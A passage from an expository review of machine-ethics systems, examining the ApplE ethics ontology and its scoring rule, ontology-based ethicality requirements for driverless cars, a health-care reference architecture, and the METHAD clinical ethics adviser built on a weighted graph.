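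The second module describes the event being judged. An event has a time, a place, a domain and participants. An active agent performs an action with some intention, and a passive agent experiences its effects. Each consequence of the action has a severity, a utility (whether it is good, bad or neutral) and a duration.

Normative ethics connects the two modules. ApplE recognises three families of ethical theory, and *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* (2018) gives their standard definitions. Utilitarian theories, the best-known form of consequentialism, judge an action by its total benefit or harm to everyone involved. Deontology starts from principles that nobody may violate. In virtue ethics, the best action is the one a virtuous person would perform. ApplE associates consequentialism with an action's consequences, deontology with the principles the action upholds or violates,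 and virtue ethics with the agent's intention.

The last of these is the weakest. Aijaz and colleagues say that virtues are hard to break down into discrete values and that moral intention can give some insight into them. But a person can mean well and still be careless, and many virtue ethicists would count carelessness as a fault of character. *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* formalises virtue ethics directly, using learning and a theory by the philosopher Linda Zagzebski.

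### What the axioms commit a user to

Four of the published axioms bear most directly on moral judgement:

```
EthicalPrinciple    ⊑  ∃violatedBy.Action
EthicalIssue        ⊑  ∃resolvedBy.Philosophy
MorallyRightAction  ⊑  ∃upholdsPrinciple.EthicalPrinciple
Consequentialism ⊓ Deontology ⊓ Virtue  ⊑  ⊥
```

Aijaz and colleagues explain the first axiom as meaning that an action may violate an ethical principle. In OWL, it means that for every ethical principle there is some action that violates it. If a hospital adds a new principle, the reasoner will infer that somebody has already broken it. This does little damage in practice, since most principles have been broken by someone, but it is the same mistake as trying to require consent with an axiom stating that every disclosure has consent.

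The second axiom is the stronger claim that every ethical issue is resolved by at least one philosophy. One of the queries on ApplE returns abortion and euthanasia among the issues that the philosophies of bioethics resolve, but few bioethicists would agree that these issues are resolved. Naming the relation "addressed by" would have been safer.

Under the third axiom, a morally right action always upholds at least one principle, though it may violate others. A morally wrong action always violates at least one. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so the reasoner cannot infer that an action is right just because it upholds a principle. ApplE uses SWRL rules for that step.

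In the last axiom, the symbol ⊥ stands for the empty class, so the axiom means that nothing belongs to all three families of theory (consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics). Aijaz and colleagues interpret it as the stronger claim that the three have nothing in common. But a theory that belonged to only two of the families would satisfy the axiom. To exclude such a theory, the developers would need a separate axiom for each pair of families, or OWL's built-in statement that several classes are pairwise disjoint.

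It is debatable whether they should want the stronger version. *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (2024), a critique of a well-known benchmark for testing language models' moral judgement, points out that rule utilitarianism relies on rules, as deontology does, but selects them by their consequences. It also points out that every moral theory can accommodate character traits, while virtue ethics treats them as fundamental. A philosopher could therefore accept disjoint classes if membership depends on what a theory treats as fundamental, but not if it depends on whether a theory mentions rules, consequences or character, because most theories mention all three.

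*Is ETHICS about ethics?* criticizes the ETHICS benchmark for testing deontology through obedience to rules and virtue ethics through the recognition of character traits. ApplE is open to the same objection because it links ethical theories to scores. Deducting a point for a violated principle is not specific to deontology, since a rule utilitarian might deduct it too.

### The opioid case

The main worked example comes from the epidemic of addiction to prescription painkillers in the United States. A doctor prescribes thirty tablets of OxyContin, a powerful opioid, to a teenager who has had dental surgery. The doctor wants to spare the patient several trips to the clinic but does not fully understand how addictive the drug is over long periods. Such a large dose is also against policy. The tablets relieve the pain, but the patient becomes addicted.

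Aijaz and colleagues conclude that the doctor was at fault despite good intentions. They apply principlism, a bioethics approach based on four principles: justice, nonmaleficence, beneficence (doing good) and autonomy. In ApplE, the prescription upholds beneficence but violates nonmaleficence and responsibility. Their argument depends largely on responsibility, which is not one of the four principles, because they use it to record that the doctor should have known more about the drug.

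The knowledge base describes one consequence, addiction, as bad, long-term and significant, and the other, pain relief, as good and short-term. A query for the severity of the pain relief returns "moderate", although the description of the case calls it mild. This difference can matter once a rule turns these words into numbers.

### The scoring rule

Aijaz and colleagues print the SWRL rule for morally wrong actions and provide their rules in an online repository. With its names and arithmetic simplified, the printed rule has roughly this form:

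```
Action(?a) ∧ hasConsequence(?a, ?c)
  ∧ severity(?c, ?s) ∧ utility(?c, ?u) ∧ duration(?c, ?d)
  ∧ Agent(?g) ∧ intention(?g, ?i)
  ∧ violates(?a, ?p) ∧ score(?p, ?v)
  ∧ upholds(?a, ?q) ∧ score(?q, ?w)
  ∧ (?s × ?u × ?d) + ?i + ?v + ?w < 0
    → MorallyWrongAction(?a)
```

The rule multiplies the three scores of a consequence, then adds separate scores for the agent's intention, a violated principle and an upheld principle. If the total is below zero, the rule classifies the action as morally wrong.

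The scores in this example are illustrative and do not come from ApplE. Severity ranges from 1 (mild) to 3 (significant), and duration is 1 (short-term) or 2 (long-term). Utility is −1 for a bad consequence, 0 for a neutral one and 1 for a good one. A good intention or an upheld principle scores 1, and a bad intention or a violated principle scores −1.

| | Addiction | Pain relief |
|---|---|---|
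| Severity | 3 | 2 |
| Utility | −1 | 1 |
| Duration | 2 | 1 |
| Product of the three | −6 | 2 |
| Good intention | 1 | 1 |
| Violated principle | −1 | −1 |
| Upheld principle | 1 | 1 |
| Total | −5 | 3 |

The addiction gives a total of −5, so the rule classifies the prescription as morally wrong. Aijaz and colleagues report the same classification when they run their own rules on the case.

### One consequence at a time

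The table has two totals because of how SWRL works. *SWRL* (Horrocks, Patel-Schneider and colleagues, 2004) defines a binding as an assignment of the rule's variables to things in the domain. The rule's conclusion must hold for every binding that satisfies its conditions. The prescription has two consequences, two violated principles and one upheld principle, so there are four combinations. Two include the addiction and total −5, and two include the pain relief and total 3. One total below zero is enough to make the action wrong, whatever the other totals are.

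This gives the expected answer for the opioid prescription but fails in other cases. Suppose a surgeon amputates an unconscious crash victim's crushed leg to save the patient's life. The operation upholds beneficence, but someone records that it violates autonomy because the patient could not consent. The loss of the leg is bad, significant and long-term, so its product is −6 and its total is −5, the same as for the addiction. The rule classifies the amputation as wrong because the patient's survival, though also in the knowledge base, belongs to a different binding and never offsets the loss.

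If the rule for right actions has the same form but requires a total above zero, the prescription will also be classified as morally right because of the pain relief, while still being classified as morally wrong because of the addiction. If the ontology declares the two classes disjoint, the knowledge base becomes inconsistent. Otherwise, the action receives both labels and another program has to choose between them.

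ApplE may also classify the opioid prescription as grey. A query for the kind of action that both upholds and violates ethical principles returns MorallyGreyAction, and the prescription does both. If ApplE defines a grey action as any action that upholds one principle and violates another, rather than only stating that all grey actions do so, then the prescription is grey as well as wrong. The same would be true of every action that the printed rule can classify as wrong, because the rule requires the action to uphold one principle and violate another.

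Because of that requirement, the printed rule cannot label an action "morally wrong" if the action upholds no principle. If a poisoner kills a relative for money and upholds no principle, for example, nothing in the knowledge base can fill the variable for an upheld principle, so the rule does not apply to the murder. The repository may contain another rule for such cases. If not, the developers could add one, or give every action a placeholder principle with a score of zero.

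The poisoner can also affect other people's verdicts, because the printed rule does not require the agent with the intention to be the one who performed the action. Suppose a well-meaning dentist pulls a tooth and leaves the patient sore for a day, and someone records that the action violates nonmaleficence and upholds beneficence. The soreness scores −1, and the dentist's good intention brings the total to 0. Because this is not below zero, the rule does not classify the extraction as wrong. If the same knowledge graph contains the poisoner, however, the rule can combine the dentist's action with the poisoner's intention, which makes the total −2 and the extraction wrong. In a graph with a thousand agents, the rule can combine each action with a thousand intentions. The opioid example does not reveal the problem because it describes only one doctor. Adding the condition doesAction(?g, ?a)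 would solve it, and ApplE already has that relation.

Adding up all the consequences would take a larger change. SWRL cannot collect every consequence of an action and total the scores. Such a total would also be unsafe under the open-world assumption, because an action may have consequences that nobody has recorded. SPARQL can total whatever the graph contains, and some of the queries that Aijaz and colleagues wrote to test ApplE already count principles and actions. A query that added every score once would give the opioid prescription a total of −4, from −6 and 2 for its consequences, 1 for intention, −2 for two violations and 1 for beneficence. The amputation, with survival scored at 6, would total 1. Both results look reasonable, but the scale is too coarse because it treats a life and a leg as equally significant.

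### What a single score leaves out

Multiplying the scores can also make a harm count as a benefit, because two negative scores give a positive product. In the illustrative scale, only utility can be negative. But suppose a modeller treats severe harm as a negative quantity and gives the addiction a severity of −3. Its utility is still −1, so the product is (−3) × (−1) × 2 = 6, the total becomes 7, and the addiction counts in the doctor's favour. Whether ApplE allows this error depends on the range of its scores. Its developers could prevent it by requiring severity and duration to be positive, which a SHACL shape can check.

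Missing data can prevent ApplE from classifying an action as wrong. One of its axioms gives every consequence some severity, but the reasoner cannot do arithmetic without a specific value. If nobody enters the severity of the addiction, the rule counts only the pain relief and does not classify the prescription as wrong. A program that treated the absence of a "wrong" label as approval would make the same mistake as one that sent Anna's record because it had derived no prohibition.

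The scale also determines which moral theory prevails. In the example, a consequence can contribute from −6 to 6 points, while violating a principle subtracts one. A doctor who enrolled patients in a trial without asking them could therefore offset the violation of autonomy with any significant lasting benefit. A deontologist would reject that result. Raising the penalty to 100 would satisfy the deontologist but not the utilitarian. No setting is neutral between the two, so although ApplE represents all three families of theory, whoever sets the numbers has to choose among them.

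The Andersons had already found problems with addition when they abandoned JEREMY's sums and rejected linear weights for MedEthEx. METHAD, a later clinical ethics adviser, also attaches weights to principles, though on a graph. ApplE uses addition again, but its paper doesn't explain how the method would avoid the problems the Andersons found.

Adding up every consequence would not remove the difficulty, because the total depends on how finely the modeller describes what happened. Addiction is one consequence, but the modeller could also list a lost job and an estranged family, and each addition would lower the total. The harm of addiction already counts twice, as a bad consequence and as the reason the prescription violates nonmaleficence. Which description is right is debatable, but the modeller has to choose one before applying the rule.

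The classification also depends on luck. Suppose a second doctor writes an identical prescription, with the same ignorance and against the same policy, but the patient takes four tablets and throws the rest away. The only recorded consequence is pain relief, so the printed rule does not classify this prescription as wrong. Some philosophers accept that results can make one careless act worse than another. The problem is more immediate for decision support, because the doctor has to decide before either outcome occurs. The rule would need predicted consequences and their probabilities, but unlike JEREMY, it has no term for probability.

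Aijaz and colleagues observe that comparing the available courses of action is easier than giving a consequence an absolute score. This seems right, and MedEthEx worked by making such comparisons. But the printed rule compares an action only with zero. It doesn't take into account whether the doctor could have prescribed five tablets or a different drug, which is probably the first thing a colleague would ask.

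### Competency questions and other checks

ApplE's developers followed a modified version of SAMOD (Simplified Agile Methodology for Ontology Development), in which a team builds an ontology in short cycles and tests it after each one. An applied ethicist helped choose the classes at the start and later helped model the opioid case. The tests use competency questions, which the ontology should be able to answer, and the answers its developers expect. The paper mentions about twenty of these questions in the main text and lists thirty in an appendix.

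Some of the questions concern the ontology's general content, such as which philosophy may help to resolve deforestation (deep ecology). Others concern the opioid case. When queried for the principles that the doctor's action violates, ApplE returns responsibility and nonmaleficence. The team wrote the simpler queries in description logic and the more complex ones in SPARQL.

These questions usefully test whether the ontology stores and retrieves what its developers intended. If the answer about the doctor had been "autonomy", they would have known that a link was wrong. But the answer is correct only in that it matches what they entered. The query about issues in bioethics also passes, even though it returns the claim that someone has a resolution for abortion.

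One SPARQL query selects actions by the doctor that violate no principle. It returns none, as expected, because the one action on record violates two principles. But SPARQL treats an unrecorded violation as no violation, so the query would return an action by the doctor as blameless if nobody had evaluated it yet.

Aijaz and colleagues also ran standard technical checks. The reasoner HermiT found that the ontology was consistent and that every class could have members. OOPS!, a scanner for common design errors, reported none. Neither check would detect that the rule ignores a patient's survival. The team also assessed ApplE by hand on several quality measures, including use by others, and acknowledged that no other developers had adopted it yet.

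The ApplE team modelled three scenarios. In the opioid case, the rule's verdict on the doctor matches the team's own. This falls well short of output agreement, since the same team described the case, assigned the scores and judged the result. A fair test would need cases and verdicts from ethicists who had not seen the rule, preferably including some amputation cases. The evidence for ApplE is therefore limited to logical consistency and successful retrieval. Nobody has measured whether ApplE affects decisions, and no doctor appears to have used it to make one.

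### Explicit rules and learned judgements

The main alternative is to let a system learn moral judgements from examples. Aijaz and colleagues object that such systems rely on data and lack a structured understanding of ethical theory. They cite the Moral Machine, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project that collected the public's answers to dilemmas about whom a driverless car should spare, and doubt that such crowdsourced answers reliably reflect practical ethical reasoning. They want software to refer to a fixed account of ethics that people can inspect, and they warn that machines without accountability and explainability will have catastrophic consequences.

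The argument about inspection is the strongest. Anyone who reads ApplE's rule can see that it ignores survival or wrongly uses a poisoner's intention, and can propose a fix. Finding a comparable fault in a trained neural network would take many test cases, and fixing it might introduce new faults. A doctor can also see from the rule which consequence and which principles produced a verdict. But the rule gives no reason why an addiction should count for −6 and a violated principle for −1, and the doctor would be most likely to dispute those weights.

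The objection to crowdsourced data is weaker as an argument for ApplE, because one ethicist and two ontology engineers are not obviously a better source of scores than a large survey. Explicit rules can also be learned. MedEthEx learned its principle from cases, and people could still read the resulting rule.

The comparison is more pressing now that people use language models as moral advisers. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of these models. They found that the evaluations focus mainly on whether a model matches human judgements on carefully chosen scenarios, and argue that this may not test the reasoning that real use requires. ApplE has not yet been given such tests, but the same criticism would apply equally to a rule-based system that passed them.

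Aijaz and colleagues concede some of this. In a footnote, they admit that the rule for morally grey actions is too rigid and suggest that a learning model could handle grey areas better and set the thresholds for them. That would leave the hardest cases to the kind of system they distrust. They also accept that a consideration missing from the ontology might have changed a verdict, though they do not expect this to happen often.

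ApplE's developers expect people to use it first in domains with well-established norms and a lower risk of serious harm. A simpler check may be enough there. The doctor in the opioid case broke a policy on doses, which a hospital could write as a SHACL shape with a maximum number of tablets. The check would flag the prescription before the pharmacy filled it, without scoring the doctor's intentions or an addiction that had not yet happened.

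## Ethical requirements and reference architectures at the design stage

A hospital that wants to limit opioid doses can also make the limit a design requirement, for example by having developers build an order form that rejects doses above it. An ontology may help the developers arrive at this requirement, but the finished form would work without the ontology.

Requirements engineering establishes what a software system must do, and for whom, before it is built. *An ontology-based approach to engineering ethicality requirements* (Guizzardi, Amaral and colleagues, 2023) brings ethics into this process with a method called Ontology-based Requirements Engineering (ObRE), using a driverless car as its example.

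Guizzardi's group earlier defined "ethical requirements" as requirements derived from ethical principles or codes, a definition Balasubramaniam quotes in *Transparency and Explainability of AI Systems*. The 2023 paper uses "ethicality requirements" instead, because the requirement itself is neither ethical nor unethical. It is a requirement for an ethical system, just as a usability requirement is a requirement for a usable one.

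A car built to such requirements would be an implicit ethical agent in Moor's sense. *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence* argues that all robots and AI systems should at least be implicit ethical agents. It describes a logical but technically very challenging next step as an "ethical governor", a process that evaluates the consequences of actions while the robot runs.

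### From principles to requirements

Guizzardi and Guizzardi (2024) summarise the method in *Ontology-Based Requirements Engineering*. Researchers first analyse a type of requirement and build an ontology of the concepts behind it. They then apply the ontology to particular cases and derive guidelines for questioning the people the system will affect. Finally, an analyst uses the guidelines to write requirements in any established format, such as a table, user stories or a diagram of actors and their goals.

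The analysis starts from four principles in *AI4People* (Floridi and colleagues, 2018), an ethical framework for AI. A principle such as "beneficence" gives engineers little guidance, so the method replaces each one with more concrete concepts.

| Principle | Concepts | Example for the driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | Gain events, intentions | Choose the quicker route |
| Nonmaleficence | Loss events, intentions | Keep enough distance when overtaking |
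| Autonomy | Delegation, duties, permissions, powers | Do not change destination unless the passenger asks |
| Explicability | Decisions, options, criteria | Explain the choice of route |

The first two rows draw on the Common Ontology of Value and Risk, in which a gain event helps a stakeholder's intentions and a loss event harms them. A stakeholder is anyone with an interest in the system, such as a passenger or a pedestrian. The analyst can therefore ask what each stakeholder wants to achieve and which events would help or prevent it. These questions are easier to answer than "What would be beneficent?"

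People's intentions may conflict. Guizzardi and Guizzardi count stopping for a pedestrian at a crosswalk as beneficence. Stopping benefits the pedestrian, who intends to cross, but slightly disadvantages a passenger who intends to arrive early. The definitions help the analyst identify who gains and who loses, but they do not determine whose intention should prevail. Under these definitions, speeding would also count as a gain for an impatient passenger, so the analyst has to include the people outside the car.

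For explicability, the method uses an ontology of decision-making, in which a system evaluates several options against criteria and chooses one. An explicability requirement is that the system must state the options, the criteria and its choice. For example, the car might report that it compared the motorway with the coast road and chose the motorway because it was ten minutes quicker.

*AI4People* divides explicability into the questions of how a system works and who is responsible for the way it works. The two example requirements in Guizzardi and Guizzardi both concern the car's reasons for a choice. An injured cyclist could learn from them why the car overtook, but not which company or person is responsible.

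The analysis also assumes that the car's software compares distinct options, as a route planner does. A neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands may not do this, and any explanation of why the car overtook would then be a reconstruction that could be wrong.

### One requirement from principle to test

Guizzardi and Guizzardi derive the requirement about destinations as follows:

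1. The principle of autonomy calls for a balance between the decisions people keep and those they delegate to the system.
2. The passenger delegates some decisions to the car. In this example, the choice of destination stays with the passenger.
3. The delegation creates social positions, such as duties and permissions, which regulate what the car may do on the passenger's behalf.
4. The analyst writes the requirement that the car "does not have permission to change destination without the passenger's explicit request".

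Their example ends with this sentence, and testers must turn it into something they can check. One way is to state what must be true of every change of destination c on every trip t:

```
∀c ∀t ( changesDestination(c, t) →
        ∃p ( passengerOn(p, t) ∧ explicitlyRequests(p, c) ) )
```

The car may change its destination only if a passenger on that trip has requested the change. A tester could set the destination to a railway station in a simulator, then give the car reasons to go elsewhere, such as a low battery or a command from the manufacturer's server. The car fails if its log contains a new destination but no passenger request for it. If the car logs every request, the tester can safely conclude that a request missing from the log was never made. A hospital can rarely be sure that its files record every consent, so a missing record there doesn't show that the patient did not consent.

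Writing the formula also raises questions that the sentence leaves open. If two passengers disagree, a request from either one satisfies the formula. Someone must decide whether a child's request counts. If the only passenger loses consciousness, the car may not divert to a hospital, although nonmaleficence seems to require it.

At the design stage, the analyst can rewrite the requirement to allow medical emergencies, and the programmers can build the exception into the car. Unlike in the flood example, no reasoner then has to withdraw a conclusion. The disadvantage is that if nobody thought of an exception during design, cars already on the road will lack it until the manufacturer updates their software.

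Other requirements in the example need to be more specific before anyone can test them. "Enough distance" might become 1.5 metres. "Defensive driving behavior" would probably have to be split into a dozen separate requirements, and most of the ethical judgement would lie in setting the numbers in them.

Developers also need to trace each requirement back to its origin. Duarte, whose thesis develops an ontology-based theory of such tracing, argues that it helps to control change and reduce risk. A small graph is enough to record the links:

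```
req-12    derivedFrom    autonomy
req-12    restricts      changeDestination
test-40   verifies       req-12
```

If a new law allowed cars to divert in an emergency, the team could follow these links to find the requirement and the test they would have to revise. A SHACL check could also report any requirement without a test, but it could not detect a bad test. If test-40 simulated only passengers who asked for a new destination, every link would be in place and the car could still obey the manufacturer's server.

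### Conflicts as the list grows

ObRE lets the analyst choose the format for the requirements. If she writes them as sentences in a table, people have to find conflicts by reading, and a list of 40 requirements contains 780 pairs, any of which may conflict.

In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) automate part of this search. They represent human values as normative goals alongside the system's functional goals, then turn the goals into social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements. Software checks whether the requirements are well formed and detects conflicts, so that people can negotiate them before anyone builds the system. The case study is a network of medical sensors worn on the body, where a rule to alert a doctor whenever a patient's heart rate rises could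 conflict with a rule to respect the patient's wish not to share readings at night. The study shows that the approach is feasible, but not that the finished sensors treat patients better. The approach does not appear to depend on an ontology, so formal requirements may allow conflicts to be detected before the system is built without one.

*Towards Ontology-Based Requirements Engineering for IoT-Supported Well-Being, Aging and Health* (2022) cites the view that requirements engineers should write the definitions themselves, which would require them to learn how to build ontologies. In *Ethical AI*, Sharma, Kyosev and Kunkel (2025) propose reusable "ontological blocks", each encoding one concept such as ownership, but they acknowledge that making blocks that do not contradict one another is labour-intensive. They also conclude that their monitoring system effectively identifies ethical risks,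 but they did not test it empirically. Their investor-protection example only describes how a voice assistant might restrict a client's access to risky products.

### A reference architecture for health care

A reference architecture is a general template for designing one kind of system. *Designing and Managing Advanced, Intelligent and Ethical Health and Social Care Ecosystems* (Blobel, Ruotsalainen and colleagues, 2023) presents one for health care, where "ecosystem" means all the people, organisations and devices involved. The architecture covers much more than a list of requirements for one car.

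The architecture is based on an international standard, ISO 23903:2021, which describes a system along three dimensions: the subject areas involved, such as medicine and law; the level of detail, from the whole system down to its smallest parts; and the stage of development, from a description in the experts' own terms to data models and database schemas. Blobel and colleagues insist on starting with the experts' description, because developers cannot tell from data alone whether two systems are compatible. For example, two clinics may each have a database field named "consent", but one records consent to treatment and the other consent to research. Merging the fields would cause no technical error but would breach many patients' wishes.

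This is a good reason to involve experts early. Blobel and colleagues go further and claim that natural language allows a rich yet "decidable" representation of real-world concepts. That is doubtful because decidability depends on fixed rules of inference, which ordinary English lacks.

The architecture represents norms in its policy domain, which developers can divide into ethical, legal and contextual policies, the individual policy of the person receiving care, and the provider's policy for its processes. Suppose a heart patient's sensor sends readings to a clinic, and a researcher there asks for them. Privacy law may allow the transfer under certain conditions, the clinic's process may require a signature, and the patient's policy may rule out research.

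Blobel and colleagues use existing ontologies to represent these policies formally. For security and privacy, they use the policy ontology of ISO 22600:2014, an access control standard that Blobel helped create. For ethics, they use IEEE 7007-2021, which co-authors Prestes and Houghtaling helped develop. These ontologies provide a common structure for describing the policies on the sensor readings. An implementer would still have to rank the policies, as Borboni and colleagues did for stroke rehabilitation.

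The implementer would also have to supply the enforcement. Blobel and colleagues write that policies control the behaviour of the ecosystem and that governance needs enforcement, but they describe no component that would stop the researcher from receiving the readings. By contrast, in *GRAILS*, Kulkarni and Ramanathan (2025) built a program that masks or alters sensitive data when it is requested, though the program relies on fuzzy-logic trust scores and a language model instead of an ontology.

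Blobel and colleagues report that practical projects and international standards have widely adopted their theoretical approach. Both examples they name are standards, one for machine-readable privacy terms and one for modelling privacy and security data, and Blobel himself was strongly involved in such work. This adoption shows that the model is useful for writing other specifications, but it is not evidence that fewer patients have their data shared against their wishes.

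### Whether a requirement reaches the product

Ethical norms encoded as requirements at the design stage can shape every decision the finished system makes, without relying on a busy user to read a warning. They can also rule out a harmful design while changes are still easy to make. Guizzardi and Guizzardi consider attention to ethics at this stage paramount to guaranteeing trustworthy systems.

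Recording a requirement does not guarantee that a team will follow it. Agbese, Mohanani and colleagues (2023), drawing on earlier research, report that product teams rarely raise ethical requirements with executives, because such requirements have little influence on product strategy unless a law, such as a privacy law, is involved. Among executives, ethics may amount to public relations, social responsibility projects and the occasional emergency measure. A car company's managers might never hear of the rule about destinations, or might drop it when a shopping centre offers to pay for detours.

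*Ethics by design and ethics of use approaches for artificial intelligence*, the European Commission's guidance for the EU research funding programme Horizon Europe, derives requirements from principles. Following it is voluntary. The Commission does not treat early design as sufficient and leaves room for additional measures to ensure that a system complies with ethical principles and the law.

Some requirements would also make no difference even if everyone obeyed them. One of Guizzardi and Guizzardi's examples is the car's duty to follow traffic laws, which any manufacturer would presumably have included anyway. The rule about destinations is more likely to have an effect because it forbids something a company might profit from building.

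The published evaluations do not show how often this happens. Guizzardi, Amaral and colleagues compared the requirements for the driverless car with those from a similar case, and checked how well their method covered the EU's guidelines for trustworthy AI. These checks can reveal missing topics, but not whether a car drives differently as a result. Amaral, Guizzardi and colleagues had earlier studied a real system, the Brazilian payment service Pix, in *Trustworthiness Requirements* (2021), but for trustworthiness rather than the ethical principles. In 2024, Guizzardi and Guizzardi still hoped to evaluate their ethics work in real cases.

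They also planned to add justice, the remaining principle in *AI4People*. Without it, an analyst could require the car to detect 99% of pedestrians and overlook that most of the pedestrians it misses use wheelchairs.

Researchers could test the ObRE guidelines directly by giving several development teams the same brief and having half of them use the guidelines while the other half use their usual methods. Evaluators who did not know which team had built which system could then run all the systems through the same scenarios. If the guidelines led to longer lists of requirements but the cars behaved alike, the method would have improved only the documents. Even if the guidelines improved the cars' behavior, the benefit would depend on the company's release process. The rule about destinations protects passengers only if a failed test can stop the car from going on sale, and managers or regulators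 have to provide that authority.

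## METHAD, a clinical ethics adviser built on a weighted graph

METHAD (Medical Ethics Advisor) is a program that recommends for or against a medical treatment when the choice raises an ethical problem. It gives its advice at the moment of decision, unlike the design requirements for the driverless car. A team at the Technical University of Munich developed it, and *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) presents it as a proof of concept.

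METHAD is a fuzzy cognitive map, a graph whose nodes stand for concepts and whose links have numerical weights for how strongly one concept raises or lowers another. It is not a formal ontology, because it has no axioms or reasoner, and its links do not record facts as a knowledge graph's do. It is still relevant to encoding norms, because its graph includes ethical principles as nodes and its developers compared its verdicts with those of human experts. It covers a wider range of dilemmas than MedEthEx, the only earlier clinical ethics adviser that METHAD's developers knew of.

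Meier and colleagues also considered symbolic rules and deep neural networks. Symbolic rules work with true and false, and the many interacting factors in a clinical case would require a long list of convoluted rules. Deep neural networks can handle vague information, but they need far more cases than the team could collect, and it is hard to tell what each unit represents. METHAD has only 21 nodes and 54 connections, and its developers chose what each node represents.

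### How activation moves through the graph

Each node has an activation, a number between 0 and 1. At every step, a node multiplies the activation of each node that influences it by the weight of the link between them, adds up the results, and squeezes the total back into the range from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped function. Meier and colleagues describe this procedure in words. With the logistic function, a common choice of S-shaped function, it becomes:

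```
A_i(t+1) = f( Σ_j w_ji · A_j(t) )       where  f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λx))
```

Here A_i(t) is the activation of node i at step t, w_ji is the weight of the link from node j to node i, and λ sets how steep the curve is. The steps repeat until the activations stop changing. The output node's final activation is the recommendation, from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour).

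Suppose a competent adult refuses a blood transfusion that would save her life. An invented graph for this case has four nodes: the benefit of the transfusion, the patient's refusal, respect for autonomy, and the recommendation to treat. Benefit raises the recommendation with a weight of 0.6. Refusal raises autonomy with a weight of 0.8, and autonomy lowers the recommendation with a weight of −1. The two inputs, benefit and refusal, stay fixed at 1, and λ is 5.

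| Step | Benefit | Refusal | Autonomy | Treat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.13 |

At step 1, the recommendation is f(0.6) = 0.95, because the benefit has reached the output node but the refusal has reached only the autonomy node. At step 2, the refusal reaches the output too, and the recommendation falls to f(0.6 − 0.98) = 0.13. METHAD's chart for a patient who refuses life-saving treatment also shows an early spike in favour of treatment, followed by a final recommendation against it.

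Without the refusal, this graph would settle at 0.62, in favour of the transfusion. A new fact can therefore reverse a conclusion, which is not possible in OWL. Principles can also conflict, because their opposing influences partly cancel out instead of making a knowledge base inconsistent. The drawback is that no principle is absolute. If the weight from autonomy to the recommendation were −0.5 instead of −1, the recommendation would settle at 0.63, in favour of treating the patient against her will.

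### What the user enters

The user describes a case with up to 20 parameters. The first questions cover the patient's current health and likely future without the treatment, because an extra month of life may mean much more to one patient than to another. The remaining questions fall under beneficence, nonmaleficence and autonomy, three of the four principles of principlism.

For beneficence, the user estimates how much the treatment would improve the patient's life expectancy and quality of life, and how likely each improvement is. A slider records whether the patient would rather live longer or live better, since a treatment such as dialysis can prolong life while making it less pleasant. Hospitals may use any standard questionnaire to measure quality of life. Meier and colleagues warn that outsiders often underestimate how good life is for people with disabilities, so they prefer that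 patients help answer the questions.

The questions for nonmaleficence mirror these. They cover how far the treatment might shorten the patient's life or make it worse, how likely that is, and how much risk the patient will accept.

For autonomy, the user enters whether the patient is an adult and can make decisions. Clinicians usually judge capacity as yes or no, but METHAD also offers "marginally" and "moderately" capable as an experiment. If capacity is impaired, the user rates how well the patient's advance directive, a document stating her wishes in case she cannot express them, fits the present decision. If there is no applicable directive, the user rates how well a surrogate decision-maker knows what the patient would want. When nobody knows the patient's wishes, the recommendation should depend only on the other two principles.

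Grading a patient's capacity does not guarantee that the recommendation will change in proportion. In the transfusion example, halving the refusal's activation to 0.5, to represent a moderately capable patient, would raise the final recommendation only from 0.13 to 0.20. The S-shaped function is flat near its ends, so a half-strength refusal has nearly the full effect. How much weight to give a moderately capable patient's refusal is an ethical question, but here the weight depends on a technical setting.

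### Which theory to encode

Meier and colleagues had to choose an ethical theory before building METHAD. They accept that centuries of debate have not settled whether consequentialism, deontology or virtue ethics is right, and cite a 2016 study of driverless cars as an example. Most participants approved of cars that minimise total casualties, but preferred to own one that protects its passengers at all costs.

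Principlism offers a way around this dispute. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed it in 1979 as a set of mid-level principles that are drawn from everyday moral convictions and that people with different ethical theories can share. Meier and colleagues chose it because the same factors recur in many kinds of cases and are relatively easy to turn into numbers. The second reason is practical rather than ethical. Narrative ethics, which starts from the patient's own story, might suit some cases better, but a graph of 21 nodes could hardly represent it.

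METHAD leaves out the fourth principle, justice, because it proved too controversial. Justice requires a fair distribution of medical resources, but libertarians, communitarians, egalitarians and utilitarians disagree about what is fair. Health systems also differ in their priorities, with great weight placed on value for money in Britain and on individual freedom in the United States. So although principlism avoids the dispute between general moral theories, the same dispute arises over what justice means. METHAD considers only the individual patient, so if two patients need the last intensive care bed, the staff must choose between them without its help.

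Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Justice*, call this omission a missed opportunity and argue that any such algorithm that ignores justice is unethical. They consider social and economic conditions inseparable from every other factor in a decision. They have a point, since a patient's life expectancy without treatment may depend on what care she can afford. But adding a justice node would require the developers to pick one of the disputed theories for every hospital that used the program. Leaving justice to the staff is defensible as long as they know that the recommendation excludes it.

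Rahimzadeh and colleagues see a stronger case for automation when a decision depends on procedure or regulation. They help develop the Data Use Oversight System (DUOS), which assists committees that control access to human genetic data. DUOS uses standard ontologies to express what research participants consented to, so that every committee interprets the terms the same way and researchers can predict refusals. This task is more like applying the hospital's rule about sharing records than resolving a dilemma about treatment.

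### How the weights were learned

The developers and ethicists chose the nodes and links together, but a program found the weights using cases with known answers. Meier and colleagues rejected court judgments as a source of cases because the law considers factors irrelevant to medical ethics, and public surveys because a survey cannot convey the detail of a clinical case. They instead used the kind of cases that clinical ethics committees discuss, taking them from published casebooks to avoid copying the habits of their own hospital. Where a book gave no preferred solution, the team's ethicists specified what a committee would most likely decide.

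The program that set the weights was a genetic algorithm, which imitates evolution:

1. It generates many random sets of weights.
2. It runs the graph with each set on the training cases and measures how far the recommendations are from the known answers.
3. It combines the best sets into a new generation and occasionally adds a random change.
4. It repeats this process until the results are good enough or stop improving.

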